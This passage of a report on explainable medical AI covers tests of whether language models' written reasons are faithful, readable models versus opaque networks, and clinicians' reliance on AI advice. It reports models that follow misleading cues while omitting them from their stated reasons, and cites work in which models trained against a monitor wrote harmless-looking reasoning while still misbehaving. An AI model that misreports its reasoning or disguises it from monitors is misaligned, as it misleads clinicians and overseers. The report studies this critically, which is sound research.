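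A hospital can prove that a network has a shortcut by finding one circuit that detects drains and showing that it can change the diagnosis. Switching that circuit off doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone, because another circuit may also detect drains and affect the diagnosis. The hospital would still need to test the altered network on patients with collapsed lungs and no drain.

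## Reasons written by medical language models

Lindsey and colleagues had to suppress features inside Claude to find out how it got from a pregnant woman's symptoms to a question about her vision. A doctor could instead ask the model for its reasons, and it would write a paragraph about pregnancy and blood pressure. That paragraph would be far easier to follow than an attribution graph, but it might not describe how the model arrived at the question.

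Language models often write out reasons before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A model predicts each piece of text from all the text before it, so reasons written before the answer can influence the answer, though they don't always. An explanation written afterward can't have influenced the answer, but it might still correctly describe what did. Many current models write a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response for the user. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, as Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, so a doctor normally reads only the response.

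### Explaining an answer and justifying it

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. Her record mentions a swollen calf and an operation two weeks ago, and the triage nurse has typed "possible pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung). A language model reads the record, answers "pulmonary embolism", and gives the calf and the operation as its reasons.

These reasons help justify the answer, because they are true of the patient and both point to a clot. They explain the answer only if the model's output depended on them. Suppose the model just repeats whatever the nurse suggests, and would have answered "panic attack" if she had typed that. Its reasons would still help justify the answer, but they wouldn't explain it. If it had written "the triage note suggests a clot", it would have explained its answer but justified it poorly. If it had cited findings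 that weren't in the record, its reasons would have neither justified nor explained the answer.

Tests of faithfulness measure only how well a model's written reasons explain its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasons faithful if they identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how these led to the answer. The reasons don't have to cover every internal calculation. This standard resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be true. Unfaithful reasons misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even if every medical statement in them is correct.

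Researchers often skip this check. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that about 22% relied on the assumption that a model's written reasons truly describe how it works. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Testing reasons with a misleading cue

The most common test adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", when C is wrong. It has four steps:

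1. Run the model on the original question and record its answer.
2. Run it again with the cue added.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switched to the option in the cue.
4. Count how many of these cases have written reasons that acknowledge the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. Suppose researchers try 200 questions, and the cue switches 50 answers. If the reasons acknowledge the cue in 20 of those 50 cases, the rate is 20/50, or 40%. The other 150 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the cue affected them.

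The rate doesn't measure how often a model is misled. A second model might switch its answer on 10 questions and acknowledge the cue in 2 of them. Its rate is just 20%, but it gives 8 misled answers without acknowledging the cue, while the first model gives 30.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' written reasons never mentioned the ordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

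Later results look better, but they also show how much the rate depends on the set-up. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on general and scientific questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and a language model judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Another way of judging the same text gave 8,485 (82.6%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its score in the study by Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the judge counted more things as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

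The rate also varied with the type of cue. It was 35.5% when the cue was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the cue came from supposedly unauthorized access to the answer key.

### Misleading cues in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's reasons mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' almost never did. Claude still followed the hint 80% of the time, so mentioning it did not prevent the error. Putting the correct answer in the same position in every example, as Turpin and colleagues had done, made little difference to these models.

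Medical records contain more realistic cues. For instance, a mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note until it reads like an established fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested cues closer to this with 8,627 medical questions. They added one sentence supporting a wrong option, either a made-up clinical claim or a simple assertion that the option was correct. One of their three models was GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model. OpenAI has since released newer models.

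| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Responses that omitted the evidence | Responses that omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The last two columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions. They aren't faithfulness rates, because they include answers that the cue didn't change. But among the GPT-5.4 responses that omitted the assertion, 61% gave the wrong option named in it. These made up about 53% of all GPT-5.4 responses to the assertion in this subset.

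An assertion from an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, while one from the patient made it do so only 4 points more often. A nurse's mistaken triage note may therefore be more dangerous than a patient's mistaken guess.

The reasoning traces mentioned the cue much more often than the responses did. The two models with visible traces left it out of only 2% to 19% of them. Young found a similar gap using keywords. On average, models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and for gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93% and 0%. Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked another language model to identify the answers that a cue had corrupted. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's traces, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It never caught more than 32% from the responses, which are all that most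 clinicians can see.

### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasons can omit a cue and still be faithful in what they do state. In the emergency department example, the nurse's note might lead the model to give more weight to the swollen calf. An explanation that mentioned the calf but not the note would then be faithful but incomplete.

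To check this, they took reasoning that had failed the cue test and replaced all of it with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so the reasoning had affected the answer. When they ran the same questions 16 times, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's opinion at least once, but extra attempts hardly helped when the cue was in the question's metadata. Even the 90% result is little help to a clinician, who usually reads one response.

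Linzmayer and Elhadad's work partly supports the objection. They took 40 traces in which the smallest of their models had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at several points, added the opening part to the original question without the cue, and let the model finish. When the cue had been false evidence, the first 35% of a typical trace was enough to make the wrong answer at least 50% likely, compared with 72% when it had been a bare assertion. The written reasoning therefore helped to produce the wrong answer without showing where the error had come from.

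Other researchers have edited the question or the reasoning and found a weaker connection between the two. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions. For example, when they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form. Across 11 open models, an average of 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

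The unchanged answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the reasoning left out the new details, though some edits changed only a patient's age or sex, which good reasoning might not mention. When Xu and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning, for instance by deleting steps, accuracy hardly changed. Most of the models they tested were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

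Afolabi and colleagues had their models quote the words in the question that supported each step, then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would often give the same answer without one of them.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) reports a stronger connection between written reasoning and answers in two models that answer questions about medical images. Changing one attribute in a model's own written reasoning altered 32.5% of previously correct answers in one model and 46.0% in the other. Models may recover from faulty reasoning more easily when the question states the facts in words than when they have to find them in an image. A result for one model and task may not hold for another.

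### What a clinician can check

A clinician can check the reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis even if they don't faithfully describe how the model reached it. If the reasons include a swollen calf, she can examine the leg, read the record and consult a guideline on blood clots. If the reasons are correct, they support the diagnosis however it was produced. Zerilli similarly argued that ordinary reasons are usually enough to judge a decision. If the reasons include an operation that never took place, she knows something is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which step-by-step reasons seemed to help physicians judge whether a model's output was correct.

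She also has to check the record for evidence that the reasons leave out. All the model's reasons for suspecting a clot could be true even if the record contains a scan that rules one out. Checking the model's list is quicker than assessing the patient from scratch, but it isn't enough to justify the diagnosis.

The stronger objection is that checking a model's reasons on past patients may not reveal how it will fail on the next one. Suppose the model always copies the triage nurse, who is right nine times out of ten. The clinician checks its reasons for several weeks and finds them sound. Then the nurse mistakes a blood clot for a panic attack, and the model writes equally fluent reasons for panic, such as the patient's fast breathing and stressful week. Nothing in the earlier reasons could have warned the clinician that the model's answers depended on the nurse. The clinician may even mistake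 the copied diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

Barez and colleagues are similarly concerned that textbook reasons attached to a copied answer could hide systematic errors. A good record of correct answers doesn't remove this concern, because *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that in clinical decision support, the reasons for correct answers were often less causally faithful than the reasons for incorrect ones.

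A hospital could test for this problem without access to the model's weights by changing the triage diagnosis in a sample of old records and seeing how often the answer changes. But this would reveal only influences that someone had thought to test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its experiments, which check for a single cue when many factors may affect an answer.

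### How people report their own reasons

The classic evidence that people can also be wrong about their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

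In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had people memorise word pairs that made certain later answers more likely, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. For each answer, they divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. This ratio is close to a faithfulness rate, but it ranged from 0% to 244%, exceeding 100% when more people reported an influence than had probably experienced one. They concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about what causes such choices, rather than by remembering how they chose.

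Language models can give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Barez and colleagues cite an example from a study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

The evidence about people is more mixed than the stocking experiment suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from knowing how they decided. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies of choices between options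 with several attributes, such as homes to rent. Participants were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

The comparison between the shoppers and models also fails in some important ways. The shoppers apparently didn't know that position had affected them. By contrast, when gpt-oss-120b mentions a cue in its trace but omits it from its response, the information was available. Developers can also train a model's written reasons directly. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised traces that looked suspicious to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces but continued to misbehave.

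Models are also much easier to test than people. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups because they couldn't have a shopper make the same choice again with no memory of the first one. A hospital can run a model again on the same case with no record of the first run. The fact that people misreport their reasons is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a model's reasons untested.

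## Readable models and reliance on tested accuracy

Heat maps, surrogate models and written reasons all describe an opaque network after training, and any of them can be wrong. Two proposals avoid this problem. One is to replace the network with a readable model, whose calculation people can follow directly. The other is to keep the opaque network but rely on it only as far as tests have shown that it works.

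### Rudin's case against opaque models

The first proposal owes much of its popularity to Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which uses "interpretable" for what this report calls readable. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a network's calculation perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the network. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and people may not know which. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither an explanation that agrees with a network 90% of the time nor the network itself.

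The first half of the dilemma fits the small network that flags patients. Two short conditions reproduce its flags exactly, so a hospital could use those conditions instead of the network. But the conclusion about trust goes too far, because a doctor who has seen a network succeed on thousands of patients has some reason to trust it, even if the explanations of it are poor.

Rudin also points to practical problems, using the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. COMPAS isn't a neural network, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The tool also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A doctor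 has the same difficulty when she knows something about a patient and can't tell whether a risk score already includes it.

On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules was as accurate as COMPAS. It used only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. A program found the list by searching for the one with the lowest value of:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

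If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can be extremely slow in the worst case, but this one took less than a minute.

Rudin expects accurate readable models to exist in many fields because of the Rashomon set, the statistical term for all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Suppose one model is correct for 86% of 500 test patients and another for 85%. That five-patient difference could easily be chance, so the test can't establish which model is better. When many different models are this close, Rudin thinks at least one of them is probably simple. The three network designs that Anant and colleagues trained to grade breast density in 2026 fit the premise that different models can be similarly accurate, since all three reached between 70% and 73%. But all three were opaque, and a large set of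 good models might not include any that a person could read.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which whoever deploys an opaque model has to prove that no such alternative exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used. That seems too much to require, because failing to find a readable model doesn't prove that there isn't one. The weaker rule would only make companies report how accurate readable models are at the same task. This would take them little work and would show hospitals how much accuracy, if any, they gain by using an opaque model.

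### How an additive model works

For medical records and test results, one of the most useful kinds of readable model is the additive model. It gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

- x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, such as age and temperature.
- f₁ to fₙ are the functions. Each depends on one input, so people can draw it as a graph.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk.
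- The score is in log-odds. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns it into a probability.

Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every graph is a straight line.

An additive model can make exactly the same decisions as the small network. It flags a patient when a + f(b) is more than 2/3, where f(b) is b/2 for values of b up to 4/9 and b/8 + 1/6 for higher values. The graph for a is a straight line, and the graph for b becomes less steep after 4/9. Both graphs rise throughout, so raising either measurement can never remove a flag. This is hard to see from the network's equations, where b adds to the score through one node and subtracts from it through the other.

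Additive models can't represent some patterns. Suppose either of two drugs helps a patient when taken alone, but the two together do nothing. The model would have to give a high total for each drug alone and a low total for both or neither. This is impossible because the two high totals together contain the same four terms as the two low totals, so their sums must be equal. Engineers therefore sometimes add functions of two inputs, which they can draw as coloured grids.

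### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Additive models became prominent in medicine partly because of a problem from the 1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A large US project had trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

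Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that classified them as low-risk and sent them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk of dying.

The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned this rule too, because they had the same data, but nobody saw it in them. The networks could have been corrected for asthma, for example by retraining them without those patients, but the team rejected them because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. If doctors had also treated pregnant women aggressively, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could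 see the weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 graphs, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. Each prediction starts from the average score of about −2.2, which is a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the risk to about 23% or more. The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each graph averages zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of the predictions.

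The other graphs showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because whoever prepared the data had treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero.

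The redrawn graph is an expert's estimate, because the records can't show how many patients with asthma would have died without intensive care. Removing the asthma graph may still leave part of the same pattern in other inputs, such as wheezing.

The repair would also probably make the model look less accurate on the old records, because patients with asthma did die less often in them. A test on those records would therefore have favoured the dangerous version. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts that the unrepaired model is right for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but says that it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. A defender of tested accuracy can correctly reply that the test measured who died after normal care, while the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. But someone has to notice that mismatch,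 and here people noticed it because they could read the model's rules.

### Prototypes and concepts in medical images

A single pixel means nothing, so an additive model of pixels would be useless. Rudin instead describes networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has selected as typical of a category. To identify a bird, such a network might compare its head with a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head. The network calculates how similar the image is to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

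A medical example is the network that Barnett and colleagues (2021) built to judge whether masses on mammograms are malignant. Grote explains that radiologists marked the edges of masses in some of the training images, and that the training penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. For a new mammogram, the network highlights the regions it used, compares them with the edges of earlier masses and estimates the probability of cancer. Its AUROC was about 0.84, while radiologists scored 0.91. Grote considers it unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared, so the figures don't show whether the prototypes made the network less accurate.

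The network is also only partly readable, because it calculates the similarities with ordinary convolutional layers, which are hard to follow. A radiologist can see that the network matched the edge of this mass to the spiky edge of an earlier one, but not whether the spikes or similar contrast in the two images caused the match. Grote therefore says such designs have "moderate" interpretability, and keeps "strong" for models like regressions and decision trees. He also asks whether a map built into a network's last layers is really better than one added on top. The built-in map has at least one advantage, because the network's output depends on the comparison with prototypes, whereas deleting an ordinary heat map would not change the output.

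Concept-based models use findings that doctors have names for, instead of example images. The first stage estimates findings such as an irregular edge or calcium deposits, and the second calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. If the first stage wrongly reports an irregular edge, a radiologist can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes.

Such a model can still pass on information that its labels don't describe. Suppose the first stage scores an edge's irregularity from 0 to 1, and cancer is more common at one hospital than at another. It might give irregular edges 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second. A radiologist would read both scores as "irregular", but the second stage could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Training both stages together reinforces this because it improves the predictions. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of the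 hidden information, but it also removes real differences in irregularity and may make the diagnosis less accurate.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared several models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
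|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on the first task and nearly tied for first on the second. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the networks from the 1990s beat logistic regression on this pneumonia data by about 0.02. That would put them at roughly 0.86, the same as the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, also describes the additive model as equal to the best of those networks.

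Other comparisons on tabular data also found that simple models predict about as well as complex ones. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods on the same data differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again. Rudin also reports that readable models performed just as well as opaque ones in a 2018 credit risk competition, whose organisers had asked for an opaque model with explanations. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed more than twenty years ago that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. In medicine, however, losing up to 10% of predictive power could affect many patients.

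Much of this evidence is old. Rudin rightly objects to comparing a 1984 decision tree method with a 2018 neural network, but comparing a 2015 additive model with a 1990s neural network is unfair to the neural network. The inputs in all these tasks also had clear meanings before anyone trained a model.

Images are harder for readable models. Grote writes that the breakthroughs in diagnosis from images all came from deep networks, and that regressions or decision trees are unlikely to match them. Hybrids come closer. One of them, BagNet, scores small patches of an image separately and then combines the scores with a linear formula, so people can see exactly how much each patch contributed. It was nearly as accurate as the leading networks of its time on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The gap is wider still for written text, because no additive model or short list of rules can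 write a discharge summary.

Grote also doubts that small leads on benchmarks mean much. He cites a review by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, who found that the top models on one medical imaging benchmark had especially noisy results on another. A restricted model might score slightly lower on the benchmark but hold up better in other hospitals, and Grote would prefer it. He accepts that this argument is empirical and that better networks could overturn it.

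The evidence supports Rudin's position for risk scores based on ordinary records. A hospital that wants such a score should try an additive model first and ask any vendor of an opaque model how much more accurate that model is. The evidence is much weaker for scans, where the most successful readable designs still contain large opaque parts.

### Simple models that people misread

The philosopher Tim Räz has pointed out that people don't automatically understand a simple model. Size is one obstacle. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier survey with the same main title as the 2021 work, similarly warns about linear models with hundreds of inputs. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmissions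 had 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they described only the six terms that added most to the risk.

People can also misread a model that is small enough to read in full. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) disputes the common assumption that an input with a larger weight has a larger effect. One reason to doubt it is that weights depend on units. If a model measures age in decades instead of years, the weight for age becomes ten times larger, but every prediction stays the same.

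A model that is too simple for the data can also misrepresent it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test based on mortality data in which the outcome should have depended only on age and body mass index. As the true relationship became more curved, a linear model began to use irrelevant inputs as well, presumably because they partly corrected the errors from fitting a straight line to a curve. Even a doctor who read that model correctly would have drawn false conclusions about patients. Boosted trees, which are much harder to read, identified the relevant inputs more accurately.

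Even additive models can be hard to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how hard it is to answer questions such as which smallest group of inputs settles a decision. A computer can find this group quickly if the function for each input is a smooth curve. If each function is a small neural network and the inputs can take any value in a range, the problem is hard in the worst case, because even finding the lowest point of one function can be hard.

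People usually read a neural additive model by calculating each of its functions at a sample of points and drawing the graph. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. In its example from credit data, the sampled points suggest that one input guarantees a positive decision, but another input's graph dips between the points, deeply enough to reverse the decision. The paper presents a program that finds reliable limits for each function, then searches for the smallest group of inputs that guarantees the decision. The number of checks in the search grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so a model with 1,000 inputs would need about ten. Additive models are therefore still easier to analyse than ordinary networks.

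### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London defended the second proposal in 2019 by comparing opaque models with drugs. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, disputes his conclusion but repeats his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows how. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

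Doctors have also had many good explanations for treatments that didn't work as well as they believed. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong.

Grote summarises London's proposal as testing opaque models by the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. He calls this view reliabilism, and also describes a version from Durán and Jongsma (2021), who draw on the philosophy of computer simulation. They think doctors can be justified in believing a model's output on four grounds:

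- Developers have verified and validated the model.
- It has passed tests of robustness.
- It has a record of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Experts have contributed their knowledge.

Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further safeguard, but don't think it is enough alone. Grote finds the list sensible but vague, because it doesn't specify which tests a medical model should pass or how well it should do. He also objects to their definition of a reliable model as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one, because a model only slightly better than a hospital's terrible old one would count as reliable.

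Critics of after-the-fact explanations have strengthened the case for testing. Grote reports that Babic and colleagues warned clinicians in 2021 to be wary of such explanations and to concentrate on whether a model is safe and effective. Hatherley and colleagues cite them, along with Rudin and a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, for the concern that an approximate explanation adds uncertainty. A doctor who isn't sure whether to believe the network must also decide whether to believe the explanation. However, the objection is to adding explanations to opaque models, so it supports readable models as much as it supports testing.

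### New hospitals and unusual patients

The comparison with drugs is weaker when a model moves to a new hospital. Aspirin has the same chemistry everywhere, and although patients differ, researchers often assume that a good trial's results will roughly carry over. A network's output also depends on the scanner, the camera settings and the way staff label their data. Grote warns that a network may do worse even at another hospital in the same city. He cites a network that outperformed eye specialists in development but couldn't grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

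This is a reason for more testing. Each hospital would have to test the network on its own patients, and again after an update or a change of equipment. Readability alone wouldn't remove the need for these tests. Anyone could read the formula that predicted recovery from coma, yet neuroscientists couldn't say whether its predictions would hold at a new hospital. Grote agrees that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, though it makes some problems easier to find.

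An average can also hide failures within a single hospital. A network that is right about 9,500 of 10,000 patients is 95% accurate, even if its 500 errors include all 100 patients who have a rare lung disease. Reporting results separately for each group would reveal this, but only for groups that someone thought to check and that were large enough to measure. If the test included only 20 patients with the disease and the network was right about 18, its true success rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

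For a patient like this, a doctor needs some sign that the general accuracy figure doesn't apply. With an additive model, she can see that the score doesn't account for the lung disease, or that the graph for some input is based on very few patients. With an opaque network, she may get no warning. Developers can look for dangerous cases in advance. Grote describes how Tomašev and colleagues did this for a network that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They set the weights of individual inputs to zero and observed how the output changed. He considers this check useful, but the network has too many inputs for the check to guarantee stable performance.

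### What clinicians do with the output

Hatherley and colleagues' main reply to London is that a system's accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with its advice. They cite reviews and experiments on "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject a system's advice even though following it would give better results. Aversion is most common under three conditions often found in hospitals: people are experts in the subject, they have seen the system make a mistake, or they find it opaque.

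A less accurate model could do more good if doctors followed it more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors are right about 80% of patients by themselves, and that the cases where they follow a model are no easier or harder than the rest. If an opaque network is right about 95% of patients but doctors follow it in only 40% of cases, they would be right about 86% of patients. If a readable model is right about 90% but doctors follow it in 80% of cases, they would be right about 88%.

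Hatherley and colleagues conclude that developers may have good reason to build readable models even if the preference for them is only a prejudice. This practical argument would no longer apply if doctors became used to opaque systems. They also argue that the preference can be reasonable. They quote interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the system had picked an area could matter more than knowing how often it was right. They acknowledge a study of citizens' juries, whose members were *less* inclined to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings, so patients may agree with London even if their doctors don't.

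Grote thinks the important question about joint decisions is when a doctor should overrule the machine. If she doesn't know what the output depends on, she can't easily tell whether it leaves out something she knows or reflects something she missed. He judges after-the-fact explanations, reliabilism and readable models by whether they help with these decisions and with using models in new hospitals. Attribution maps can expose an obvious shortcut, but leave doctors unsure what the network responded to in the highlighted area. Reliabilism encourages proper testing, but London's version leaves doctors little to do except defer. Grote thinks readable designs are the most promising, but admits that nobody had yet shown that the mammogram network reduces diagnostic errors. He also cites research in which people struggled to notice mistakes even in simple, readable models, because they had too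 much information to take in.

The two proposals are compatible. Rudin wants readable models to be accurate, and Durán and Jongsma welcome transparency. They conflict only when the best opaque model is clearly more accurate than the best readable one, and then the hospital has to compare patient outcomes when doctors use each one. Hatherley and colleagues don't oppose all opaque systems, and a randomised trial of the kind London recommends could show that they are wrong about a particular system.

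### Consent and responsibility

A patient who agrees to take aspirin needs to know its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives, but not how it works. By the same standard, she can consent to a decision based on a neural network without understanding its weights. Grote doesn't think patients need an explanation of each output. He would rather have the doctor or the consent form explain in general terms how the system works, because interpreting charts and statistics would burden patients too much. It seems reasonable to include how often the system is wrong about similar patients, if that is known.

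Patients may also need to know what the system was trained to achieve. Suppose a network recommends surgery for throat cancer because its developers trained it to maximise survival over five years. A singer might accept a somewhat higher risk of death to keep her voice, but she can't weigh this properly if her doctor just calls surgery the best treatment. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least some obligation to follow them, even though the systems will often be black boxes. Grote notes the resulting fear that such systems will bring back paternalism, with the machine in the doctor's old role. Telling the singer what the network was trained to maximise would do much to prevent this, and wouldn't require explaining the network's calculation.

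Responsibility is harder to settle. Hatherley and colleagues list the concern that opacity makes it unclear who is to blame when a doctor follows a wrong output and a patient suffers. Rudin says a company can profit from selling an opaque model without being responsible for the quality of each prediction. Grote thinks a doctor may fail in her duty of care if she bases treatment on a prediction without knowing anything about the factors behind it.

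A doctor's fair share of responsibility for an error depends on what she was able to check. If a readable score plainly leaves out a patient's lung disease and she follows it anyway, she has made an avoidable mistake. If an opaque network fails on the same patient without warning, the fault is more likely to lie with the developers who tested it or the hospital that chose it. Replacing the network with a readable model therefore moves some responsibility onto the doctor, which is fair only if the hospital gives her the time and training to read the model.

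## Experiments on clinicians who receive explanations

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a network can lead a doctor to a worse decision, and a poor one does little harm if the doctor ignores it. To measure how explanations affect decisions, researchers compare the decisions clinicians make with and without them. The experiments below all used written cases or stored images, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

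### What to measure

Clinicians can follow wrong AI advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). An explanation may reduce one error and increase the other, so researchers need to measure clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

The table below uses invented numbers for 100 patients. The AI is right about 80 of them, and doctors only have to decide whether a disease is present.

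| | Without explanations | With explanations |
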